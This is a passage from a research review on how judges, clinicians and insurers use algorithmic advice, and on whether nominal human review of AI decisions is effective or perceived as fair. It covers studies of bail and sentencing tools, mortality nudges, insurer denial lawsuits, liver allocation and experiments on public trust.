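The judge made every final decision in the trial and set cash bail for some arrestees whom the tool would have released, so the researchers could only calculate a range for the tool's error rate. The range was still narrow enough to show that, when the outcome was a missed hearing or a new violent crime, the tool made more errors than the judge did, with or without its advice. The tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. A large language model used in place of the judge also did worse than the judge.

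Differences in design may explain why these results seem to conflict with the New York simulation, in which an algorithm clearly outperformed judges. Kleinberg and colleagues built their algorithm for the purpose and compared it with judges at equal rates of release. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of hearings, while the judge imposed it in only 25 per cent. A more lenient formula might have closed some of the gap without changing the underlying scores. Someone who thinks one violent crime is much worse than several needless demands for cash could also defend the harsher formula, for the reason Ryberg gave about unequal errors. The trial supports letting the judge decide rather than that particular tool, in one county, but it gives no reason to show her the tool's advice.

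### Judges whose overrides improve outcomes

An average can hide large differences between judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang of pretrial cases in which judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. Like the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, the study relied on the random assignment of cases to judges. Some of the 62 judges got better results than the algorithm would have.

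To find out how, the researchers collected facts from the case reports, including aggravating circumstances, the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's recommendation, and trained a model to predict each group's decisions. The extra facts made the successful judges' decisions easier to predict and the other judges' decisions harder to predict. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The other judges more often jailed defendants with out-of-state addresses, even though such an address was little help in predicting whether a defendant would misbehave.

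This is some of the best evidence that a judge can notice something important that a form omits. With only 62 judges, a few could have beaten the algorithm by luck, but luck would not explain why those judges used the extra facts so differently from the others. Still, the finding supports leaving the final decision to judges only under some conditions. Aggravating circumstances and violent charges can be written down, so a later tool could take them into account. And a court that gives every judge the same power to override will get bad overrides as well as good ones.

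### Do judges rely too much on the advice?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance in courts, citing the frequent overrides, the small effects and the declining influence of the Virginia worksheet. Judges do not simply follow the computer's recommendations. If they did, Virginia would have diverted nearly every offender recommended for diversion.

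Judges can override advice often and still show some automation bias. The Dane County advice changed decisions but did not make them more accurate, so its good and bad effects seem to have cancelled out. If so, the judge gave it too much weight in a small number of cases. Virginia judges also became harsher towards people whose box was blank. A blank box did mean a higher score, so their inference had some basis, but the worksheet was never meant to recommend prison for anyone.

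Judges may also rely on a score without believing it. Virginia has a separate tool for sex offenders, which can only raise the top of the recommended range. After it was introduced, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 24 per cent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, because they could point to it if the person they released committed a crime. Several judges told them that releasing someone who then commits a crime is far worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have committed one. This explanation is a conjecture, but if it is right, experiments on trust would miss this form of reliance.

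The low rate of compliance may also reflect how Virginia presented the advice more than the independence of judges. Judges stayed within the ordinary sentencing guidelines, which require written reasons for a departure, in about 80 per cent of cases. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a range is easier to satisfy than a single recommendation. But a state that required reasons for rejecting the algorithm's recommendation would probably see fewer rejections. Judges can defer to advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when they set bail, yet appeared to rely almost exclusively on what the prosecutor recommended.

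The review's conclusion is therefore sound for the tools it covers, most of which are simple American checklists, but it is a poor guide to how judges would respond to a better tool or to one they had to justify ignoring.

### Advice written as legal reasoning

The review excludes systems that generate legal text, and the studies of real courts described here all concern scores or short recommendations. A language model could give the judge several pages covering the facts of the fraud, the relevant law, the arguments for and against leniency, and a proposed sentence. There is good reason to expect judges to rely more on such a document.

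A judge who receives a score still has most of her work to do, because she must find her reasons and state them. A draft can supply those reasons, so accepting it saves far more time. It can also address the objections that lead judges to reject scores. Virginia judges often departed from the worksheet because it counted youth against a defendant, but a draft could discuss a young man's immaturity and still recommend prison. A judge who disagreed would then need a reason to weigh his youth differently, and no later event could show whether she or the draft was right.

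But a draft gives the judge more to check. She can compare its account of the woman's record with the file and notice any misreading of a statute. Judges may also be harder to persuade than most readers, because they spend their careers reading arguments from lawyers who want something from them. The experiments with physicians offer little guidance, since some physicians underused good written advice and others followed bad advice.

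Researchers could adapt the Dane County design to test this by giving judges closed cases with one of two equally well-argued drafts, chosen at random, recommending either two years or three. If judges with the three-year draft gave sentences nine months longer on average, three quarters of the one-year difference between the drafts would have been reflected in the sentences, even though every judge was free to reject the recommendation.

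## What happened when clinicians and insurers were given algorithmic advice

Virginia's worksheet advised judges on the sentence itself. Medical software in regular use seldom advises on an ethical question so directly. It predicts how soon a patient may die or how many days of care she will need, and the prediction affects which patients a doctor talks to about dying, or whose treatment an insurer stops paying for.

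### Prototypes and tools in use

As of 2026, AI appears to have almost no established role in clinical ethics consultation or surrogate decisions. METHAD and the patient preference predictors are still experimental. Doctors and relatives may well ask ordinary chatbots for this kind of advice, but nobody has reliably measured how often they do.

One prototype has been tested with a real committee, a tumour board rather than an ethics committee. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models the records of 17 cancer patients at a German hospital. The board, in which specialists agree on a treatment plan, discussed each patient as usual and saw the models' recommendations only after it had decided. It then changed one recommendation, because a model's output mentioned a finding on a scan that nobody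 had followed up.

The board lost nothing by rejecting the advice. It made one change in 17 cases, but this is weak evidence of how persuasive the models were, because the ethics committee that approved the study had allowed a change only if a model raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged. The board had good reason to be careful, since its members marked 27 per cent of their ratings of one model, and 17 per cent of their ratings of the other, as involving potentially hazardous information. The models also differed on whether to aim for a cure or only to relieve symptoms, which depends partly on what the patient would put up with. One model agreed with the board in 16 cases. The other agreed in 10 and mostly asked for more tests in the remaining seven. Both were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so larger models might do better.

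*Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a review of the field, finds that predicting death is the most studied use of machine learning in end-of-life care, and at least one large American cancer centre routinely uses such predictions.

### Prompts to talk about dying

Most people with cancer die without any record that a doctor asked what mattered to them. Doctors are often too optimistic, and oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to twelve months. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested whether an algorithm could help, in a randomised trial with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. All the clinics began with usual care and adopted the new system in stages, in random order, so the researchers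 could compare clinics that had it with clinics still waiting.

Every Thursday, the algorithm used health records to estimate the chance that each patient with an appointment the following week would die within 180 days. Each clinician then received an email with a link to a list of up to six patients with the highest risk, excluding anyone below 10 per cent. The list described them as patients "who may benefit" from a serious illness conversation, a structured talk about the patient's understanding of the illness and goals for treatment. The email also showed how many of these conversations the clinician had held compared with colleagues. On the morning of the appointment, the clinician got a reminder by text message.

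The clinician could tick a box to stop the reminder for a patient, or ignore it. The clinician and the patient still decided whether to have the conversation, what to say and what treatment to offer. Refusing had almost no consequences apart from a less favorable comparison in the next email.

Documented conversations rose from 77 in 2,125 visits by high-risk patients (3.6 per cent) to 304 in 1,999 (15.2 per cent), but about 85 per cent of these visits still passed without one. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have lacked time, held conversations without recording them properly, or seen patients whom the algorithm had wrongly flagged, so this figure isn't a rate of disagreement with the algorithm. The trial also doesn't show how much of the increase came from the prediction and how much from the reminders and the comparison with colleagues.

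*Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* reports a similar result from community hospitals, although the study was not randomised. Physicians who received a message about a patient's high risk of dying within 30 days were five times as likely to discuss the goals of care before discharge as physicians who received no message about similar patients.

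### Did the conversations change how patients died?

Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the Pennsylvania clinics for 40 weeks. The increase lasted. Clinicians documented conversations at 13.5 per cent of high-risk visits with the system and 3.4 per cent without it. The researchers also examined the care of patients who died.

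| Patients who died | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Had a documented conversation | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Received cancer drugs in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Entered intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolled in a hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Of the four kinds of care in the table, only the use of cancer drugs differed significantly, and that result depends heavily on statistical adjustment. The raw odds ratio is about 0.70, and the adjusted one is 0.25, a far larger effect. Among patients who died without the system in use, only 24 had received such drugs in their last two weeks, so the estimate is based on few people.

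It is also unclear whether less treatment was an improvement, because the trial didn't measure patients' mood or quality of life, or whether their treatment matched their wishes. Less treatment was better if patients had wanted to stop and nobody had asked them, but it might not have been if doctors became discouraging after seeing a patient's name on a list. In a later trial at the same cancer centre, 62.1 per cent of the patients who answered a short questionnaire said they would go through "everything" to have a chance of living longer.

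*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) describes that trial. By then the text reminders had become routine, so every clinician got them. The researchers added weekly comparisons with colleagues for some clinicians and the questionnaire for some patients. Neither addition alone raised the rate of conversations. Together they raised it from 11.2 to 14.1 per cent over six months, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. More than 80 per cent of high-risk patients still had no documented conversation.

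The algorithm's errors are easier to tolerate here than they would be in the case of the man on the ventilator. Over the 40 weeks, 35.2 per cent of high-risk patients died and nearly two thirds survived. A patient who discusses her wishes earlier than necessary may be upset, but she doesn't lose any treatment. Missed patients are a more serious concern. Of the 1,417 patients who died, 622 had not been rated high-risk, so a doctor who waited for the list would not have been prompted to speak to them.

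The clinicians don't seem to have waited for a prompt, because conversations with patients outside the high-risk group also rose, from 0.9 to 3.0 per cent of visits. The prompts may have made clinicians think about the prognosis of all their patients. The weekly emails may also have contributed, since they counted conversations with every patient, flagged or not.

### Referral unless the doctor objects

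A Tennessee trial tested offering palliative care by default, unless the patient's clinician objected. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, studied 562 patients with advanced cancer at 15 clinics. A scoring system based on national guidelines identified patients who might benefit from palliative care, which relieves symptoms and supports patients, and can be given alongside treatment of the disease. Research staff checked each score against the patient's chart. At clinics assigned to the new system, the patient's clinician received a notice, had 48 hours to object and was asked to give a reason for any objection. If the clinician did not object, a nurse telephoned the patient and offered an appointment.

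Clinicians objected in 31 of 296 cases, or about 10 per cent, most often because the patient's symptoms weren't severe enough. Of the other 265 patients, 166 agreed to an appointment. Within 12 weeks, 43.9 per cent of patients at these clinics saw a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3 per cent at the other clinics.

The software's suggestion took effect unless the clinician objected, but the patient made the final decision, because no appointment followed unless the patient accepted. More than a third of patients offered an appointment did not agree to one, so patients turned down the software's suggestion much more often than their clinicians did. This default is fairly safe when the next step is a phone call that the patient can end, but it would be much less safe if 48 hours of silence led to the withdrawal of a ventilator.

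In Pennsylvania, following the software's advice meant starting a difficult conversation during a busy clinic, while in Tennessee it meant doing nothing. Clinicians in both states took the easier course most of the time, as did judges in Virginia, who could ignore a recommendation without explaining themselves. The low rate of objection in Tennessee therefore doesn't show that clinicians there trusted their software more than Pennsylvania clinicians trusted theirs.

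Among patients who died, those at the Tennessee clinics with the new system were less likely to have received cancer drugs in their last 14 days (6 of 92, against 14 of 87 at clinics without it), though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The patients who completed questionnaires reported no better quality of life and felt no more heard and understood. About half or fewer of those who answered the first questionnaire also answered one at 24 weeks, so the study could have missed a benefit.

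### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Insurers have a financial interest in the decision, which the doctors in these trials did not have. Many older Americans get their public health insurance through private Medicare Advantage plans. When such a plan stops paying for a nursing facility, the patient must either leave or pay to stay, so the insurer's decision about payment often determines what care the patient gets.

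Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients or families sued in November 2023. They allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict, made by its subsidiary naviHealth, to deny care they still needed. The program predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database.

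UnitedHealthcare denies this. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025) that only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria, and that its staff use the tool to suggest care and help families plan. If that is accurate, humans made the final decisions with the tool's advice, but if the plaintiffs are right, physicians had only a nominal role or none.

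No court has decided which account is true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal law barred most of the claims, but he let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the accompanying duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare had stated in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The patients' case therefore rests on the insurer's promise, rather than on a general right to a human decision or on the statutes that some states have passed on insurance review.

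Much may depend on what the promise requires. UnitedHealth wanted the parties to begin by exchanging evidence only on whether it had used nH Predict "in place of" medical directors in the named patients' cases. A physician's signature on every denial might have been strong evidence that it had not. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) rejected that limit. The magistrate judge told the insurer to hand over documents on whether anyone designed the tool to supplant physicians' judgement, and records of the performance, pay and discipline of the medical directors and care coordinators who made recommendations, though not the program's source code or data. The staff records could show whether a physician who disagreed with the prediction was free to depart from it.

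Citing internal naviHealth documents, the newsletter reports that the company set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. The target would presumably apply to an average and not to each patient, but every extra day an employee allowed would still raise their risk of missing it. The claim has not been tested in court, and there is no public figure for how often the medical directors departed from the prediction.

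### What successful appeals can show

The best-known figure in the case is an alleged error rate of 90 per cent. The complaint says that about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with the other 99,800 denials left unexamined. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong denials among the rest could be much lower than 90 per cent. But even if only 30 per cent of them were wrong, almost 30,000 people would have lost coverage they were owed, compared with the 180 who regained it on appeal.

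Appeals also often reverse denials where nobody has shown that an algorithm was at fault. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found about 95 per cent of appealed denials of skilled nursing stays ended in approval, compared with 97 per cent for requests that naviHealth had processed. The two-point gap is little evidence against naviHealth in particular. Insurers may deny this kind of care too readily with or without software, or approve it too readily on appeal.

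The change in UnitedHealthcare's denial rate over time may be more telling. A Senate investigation cited in the March 2026 order found that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This doesn't isolate the program's effect, because the insurer brought in a new company to manage the claims at the same time and may also have changed its staff, targets and training. The court relied on that possibility when it ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to 2017.

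Patients and their doctors had the most reason to reject the prediction, but they had less power over it than the insurer did. Patients could appeal against a denial, though the appeal figures suggest that very few did. Those who didn't appeal could be left paying for their own care or going without it. The treating doctor could say that the patient needed to stay, but couldn't make the insurer pay.

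The case is still far from a verdict. In May 2026, an *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may be pushed back. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), entered on 1 September, let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint, gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

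### A second for each claim at Cigna

Everybody in the dispute over the health insurer Cigna agrees that physicians signed the denials. Cigna used a system called PxDx, which checks whether the insurer accepts the test or procedure on a claim for the diagnosis given. Claims that don't match go to a company doctor. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a patient's file in that time, so if the figure is right, the doctors were approving denials without reading the files.

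Cigna disputes this account. It describes PxDx as simple sorting software, not AI, and points out that the review happens after treatment, so a denial affects who pays and not whether the patient receives care. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, since a doctor can approve the output of a simple rule without checking it as easily as that of a neural network. The timing of the review is a real difference from nH Predict, although a patient who has received one unexpected bill may hesitate before the next test.

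A doctor at Cigna could in principle have opened any file and approved the claim, but spending two minutes on each claim, for example, would have turned those 100 hours into 10,000. There are no published figures on how often a doctor did so. The plaintiffs' allegation that doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second, has not been tested at trial. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of three million people, according to Hoff (2026) in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

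### A formula for donated livers

There is also an ethical case for limiting human discretion over donated organs. There are fewer livers than patients who need them, so a doctor who favours one patient disadvantages another. Until 2018, a British transplant centre that received a liver usually chose which of its own patients got it, so a patient's chances could depend on where she lived and who made the choice. Since then, the national transplant service, NHS Blood and Transplant, has offered most livers from adult donors who died after brain death to named patients across the country, in an order set by a formula. The most urgent cases are dealt with first, outside the formula.

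The formula is called the Transplant Benefit Score. It uses facts about the patient and the donor to make two predictions about the next five years:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The patient with the largest benefit gets the first offer. This is appealing because it directs each liver to the person whose life it should extend the most, but the formula counts only the first five years. In the invented example below, the last column shows what would happen if it counted 30 years.

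| | Five years: with liver | Five years: without | Benefit over 5 years | Benefit over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 28 | 4.5 years | 3.4 years | 1.1 years | 18 years |
| Patient aged 62 | 4.4 years | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 9 years |

The older patient ranks first under the five-year rule and second under the longer one. In 2023 the Financial Times reported complaints from patients and doctors that younger people were waiting too long. Arvind Narayanan and colleagues explained the statistical problem in a 2024 essay, *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Nearly everyone who receives a liver is expected to survive most of the five years, so predicted survival after a transplant hardly distinguishes between patients. The ranking then depends mainly on who would die soonest without a transplant, and younger patients tend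 to survive longer.

Defenders of the scheme answer that fewer people have died on the waiting list since it began. That is a substantial benefit, and a longer forecast would be less reliable. But these points don't fully answer the objection, because a scheme can reduce deaths overall and still spread the remaining risk in a way many people would think unfair. Survival data can't show whether an extra decade for a young patient should count for more than two years for an older one. A committee in effect decided that question when it adopted the five-year limit, and the patients affected could easily mistake its decision for a medical fact.

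A surgeon can still refuse a liver on a patient's behalf, for instance if the organ looks damaged. The patient then waits for another, at some risk, and the offer passes to the next person in the ranking. The surgeon cannot give the liver to a different patient who she thinks the formula has underrated. Every transplant therefore involves a human decision, but nobody decides to pass over a patient who stays in tenth place. Having someone make that decision would restore the discretion that the scheme was meant to remove. People who find the five-year limit unfair would probably do better to change the formula, which would help every patient in the same position.

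### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Leaving the final decision to a doctor protects patients only while the doctor can still judge well without AI. Susienka predicts that moral judgement weakens with disuse. The nearest evidence concerns a very different skill, searching the bowel during a colonoscopy for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which this help raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

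In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres began using AI in late 2021 with the three months after. The 19 doctors were all highly experienced. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. With samples of that size, chance alone makes this 6-point fall uncertain by about 4.5 points either way.

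A doctor who is used to software drawing a box around each adenoma may search less actively when the software is off. This fits the eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists looked less at cancers that the software had failed to mark. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to months of AI use, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or the clinics may have been busier. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal from a single before-and-after study, which can suggest a hypothesis but can't establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

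The centres' patients were not necessarily worse off overall, since those examined with AI may have gained more than the others lost. A doctor could dismiss a false marker after a second look, and the study didn't cover how often that happened. The harm would occur when the system failed, or in a hospital that had never bought it.

Findings about adenoma detection may not apply to ethical decisions. Finding an adenoma is a visual task, and a laboratory can confirm what the doctor removed. If a physician who relied on a preference predictor became worse at asking a daughter about her father, no test result would reveal it. The physician's skill might also decline in a different way, or not at all, because conversation isn't a visual task. The Pennsylvania clinicians' software identified patients to talk to but left the conversations to the clinicians, who also began to hold more of them with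 patients it had not flagged. A tool that drafted the conversation, or made it seem unnecessary by predicting the patient's answer, would take away that practice. Researchers could study this by recording family meetings before a hospital adopts such a tool and again on days when it is switched off, and having ethicists who don't know the dates rate how well the physicians listened.

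## What the public accepts as a fair decision

Human review might be worth having even if it changes no outcomes, because it could make people more willing to accept them. Research in legal psychology suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. If the public thinks it is unfair for a machine to pass sentence, a court has a practical reason to involve a judge, even if the judge doesn't make sentences more accurate.

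*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, who evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final authority. Participants thought the algorithm was less fair than the human, a difference researchers call the human–AI fairness gap. Adding a human reviewer removed the gap, even when the reviewer did very little.

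### How large the gap is

Three of the five researchers had measured the gap before. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave each of 1,710 Americans one of several stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In one, he seeks a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In another, the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car and he asks for bail. In the third, he waves a gun during a bank robbery, the frightened teller dies of a heart attack, and he pleads guilty to manslaughter. John loses in every story, and is refused the refund, refused bail, or given the maximum sentence of 15 years.

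The stories also varied in who decided (a human or an algorithm, both highly competent), whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the procedure was fair. The averages below come from the study's regression estimates, with the gaps between them calculated before rounding.

| | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
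|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

Across all the stories, the gap averaged 0.47 points. The researchers had thought people might accept an algorithm more readily for a refund than for a sentence, which calls for moral judgement. The gap was smallest for the refund, but the differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the algorithm that gave John 15 years as fairer than the human who refused his refund, so the ratings depended more on the story than on who decided.

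In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing raised the rating by 0.29 and understandable reasoning raised it by 0.30, with no clear difference between human and algorithm. Together, these improvements are about as large as the gap, so an algorithm that heard John and decided in a way he could follow would score about the same as a judge who did neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting". A judge who did both would still score higher, but many defendants get a judge who does neither.

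Giving reasons can also make automated decisions seem fairer. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) report an experiment with 4,250 participants on three kinds of public decision. Sufficiently individualized reasons improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and largely closed the gap between them without a human reviewer.

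### Why people prefer a human

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked participants how accurate and thorough they thought the decision-maker was, how well it understood John, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. In an exploratory analysis, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than beliefs about understanding or John's chance to speak. This suggests that doubts about a machine's ability to understand an offender were not the main reason people wanted a judge.

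Most of this preference therefore looks conditional, and it could weaken if people saw good evidence that a machine was more accurate than judges. That doesn't refute Susienka's argument about recognition, because people can be owed something they don't ask for. But defenders of her view can't claim that the public prefers human judges mainly because it wants that kind of recognition.

People who expect to be punished may have different preferences from people reading about a stranger. In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) used a public good game, in which each player gains by holding back money that would benefit the group. A human or an algorithm could penalise players who did this. Players who had broken the rules preferred the algorithm when their violation was large and the severity of the penalty was uncertain. Players thought human and algorithmic penalties were about equally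 fair, except that a human who chose a milder penalty seemed fairer. The stories about John could not show this effect because none of them included a lenient decision.

### When the judge barely looks

*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), the University of Hong Kong's prepublication summary of the newer research, describes experiments in which researchers randomly assigned participants to a robot court with no human oversight, a human court with no algorithm, or a hybrid court in which a judge used an algorithm's advice. In the human and hybrid courts, the judge's review was either thorough or brief. A brief review in the hybrid court was enough to close the fairness gap completely.

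This is surprising if beliefs about thoroughness cause much of the gap. People may assume that a judge would notice a serious error even at a glance. They may also think, reasonably, that an experienced judge can deal with an easy case quickly. Or they may care more about her power to refuse than about how carefully she looks. The first assumption is doubtful. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists, whose job was to read images, gave the right answer for only about a fifth of the images with wrong suggestions.

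Other studies also find that people see a hybrid court as fairer than a fully automated one, but not all find that people see it as being as fair as a human court. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), Demir, Rose and colleagues found that participants rated AI judges lower on procedural fairness and interactional fairness (how respectfully a person is treated), but viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones.

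*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, describes one in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than purely human ones. It also reports that people sometimes thought automated decisions fairer than human ones in high-impact health and justice cases. Public opinion of algorithms may have changed since those experiments.

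### Black liberal participants

Chen and colleagues found that human review closed the gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Earlier summaries described the racial results differently. ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, reported in a seminar summary that the gap between human and robot courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. In a later summary, the University of Hong Kong reported that Black participants rated hybrid courts less fair than White participants did.

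These descriptions are compatible, as the following invented ratings show.

| | Human court | Hybrid court | Robot court |
|---|---|---|---|
| White participants | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Black liberal participants | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Here, the gap between the human and robot courts is 0.7 points for White participants and 0.4 for Black liberals. Review closes the whole gap for White participants but only half of it for Black liberals. The changing descriptions are still a reason for caution, because subgroup differences found while exploring data are more likely than a main result to be due to chance.

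If the difference is real, one explanation is that adding a judge reassures people only as far as they trust judges. Virginia's records show that judges there sentenced Black defendants more harshly than comparable White defendants, which gives Black defendants some reason to distrust them. The experiments don't establish that Black liberals were thinking of such disparities. But a court that looked only at average approval could miss the doubts of people its judges had treated more harshly.

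### Human-washing

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate. This can happen because perceived and actual fairness can change independently. Suppose a sentencing tool recommends an unjustly long term for 15 of every 100 offenders, and the judge signs every recommendation after a glance. The same 15 people spend too long in prison as would under a robot court, but the public now thinks the procedure is as fair as an ordinary trial. People may also distrust a program that treats offenders more justly than the judges it would replace.

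Human-washing can happen without bad intentions. In a state that sentences 10,000 people a year, judges would need 5,000 hours to review each recommendation for half an hour, but about 167 hours to review each for a minute. If the public accepts both kinds of review equally, the legislature has little political reason to pay for the longer one. Public acceptance may also reduce the pressure to find out whether the tool works. A fully automated court would face hostile questions about its errors, but a judge's signature could make those questions seem unnecessary.

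People might tolerate a judge's brief review of a case but be outraged to learn that she could not have read the file. Patients sued Cigna after ProPublica reported that its doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denied claim. This is weak evidence about the public, because those patients also stood to lose money.

### Ethical advice from a machine

The results from courts may not hold in hospitals. In clinical ethics, the person whose acceptance matters most is often the patient or a relative, not a member of the public reading about someone else. The patient or relative may also be judging advice rather than a binding decision.

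Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested how people respond to ethical advice from a language model. They used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. GPT-4 was shown one of his replies as a style example, then wrote its own advice on each dilemma. In a pilot study, 187 people rated the advice without knowing who had written it. They found the two sources about equally useful on a seven-point scale, but when they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. An expert panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, though with so few experts this could be chance.

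The main experiment, with 642 participants, showed how much the source mattered.

| What participants saw | Share preferring the human |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that resistance to AI advice falls substantially once people see how good it is. The drop from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent may overstate this effect, because the question also changed. The first group said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT, while the second said which of two pieces of advice was more useful. Someone could find GPT-4's answer more useful and still want to talk to a person. A cleaner comparison is between the second and third groups, where revealing the sources raised the preference for the human by about 7 percentage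 points.

Readers judging a stranger's problem in a newspaper have little at stake. The daughter of the man on the ventilator might react quite differently to a model's advice about her father. Usefulness also measures how people receive advice, not whether it is right. If people trust fluent ethical advice once they have read it, they may trust it even when it is wrong, but the experiment did not test this by including bad advice.

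### Patients and families

Patients and their surrogates may disagree about who should decide. A major theme of the interviews with experienced surrogates was that surrogates should be in charge, but the finding cited by Earp and colleagues suggests that few patients insist on this for their own treatment once they know how often surrogates are wrong. A hospital that consulted only families could therefore overestimate how much patients want a relative to make the final decision.

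The patients' answer resembles what Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found about courts, where beliefs about accuracy counted for more than beliefs about understanding. But the questions differ. A patient can trust a surrogate to handle unforeseen changes even if the surrogate is inaccurate about what the patient wants. Patients who lose confidence in their relatives' accuracy might also prefer a physician to a predictor. To learn whether they would accept software as the decision-maker, researchers have to offer them that choice explicitly, along with the option of a relative who sees the prediction first.

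Families would probably notice some kinds of nominal review more easily than the public would in court. The daughter knows whether anyone asked for her view and whether she had time to think, but not how long the physician spent on the model's estimate before recommending withdrawal. A hospital could therefore reassure her with a physician's approval that involved no real assessment, just as a court could reassure the public with a judge's signature.

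### What people are approving

The conclusions we can draw from public approval of human review depend on why people approve. If they approve because they think the judge catches errors, a review that catches none fails to give them what they want, even if they are satisfied with it. Their preference would then be a reason to make review effective, and the ratings would show only that a court can appear to satisfy that preference. The importance of accuracy and thoroughness in the 2022 experiments favours this interpretation.

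People might instead value having a responsible official who could say no. A brief review by a judge would then satisfy them, provided the judge really had that power. This would support a final human decision as a formal arrangement, but it would not better protect the offender from a mistaken score. Widespread approval also could not by itself settle whether the state has a right to punish him in this way.

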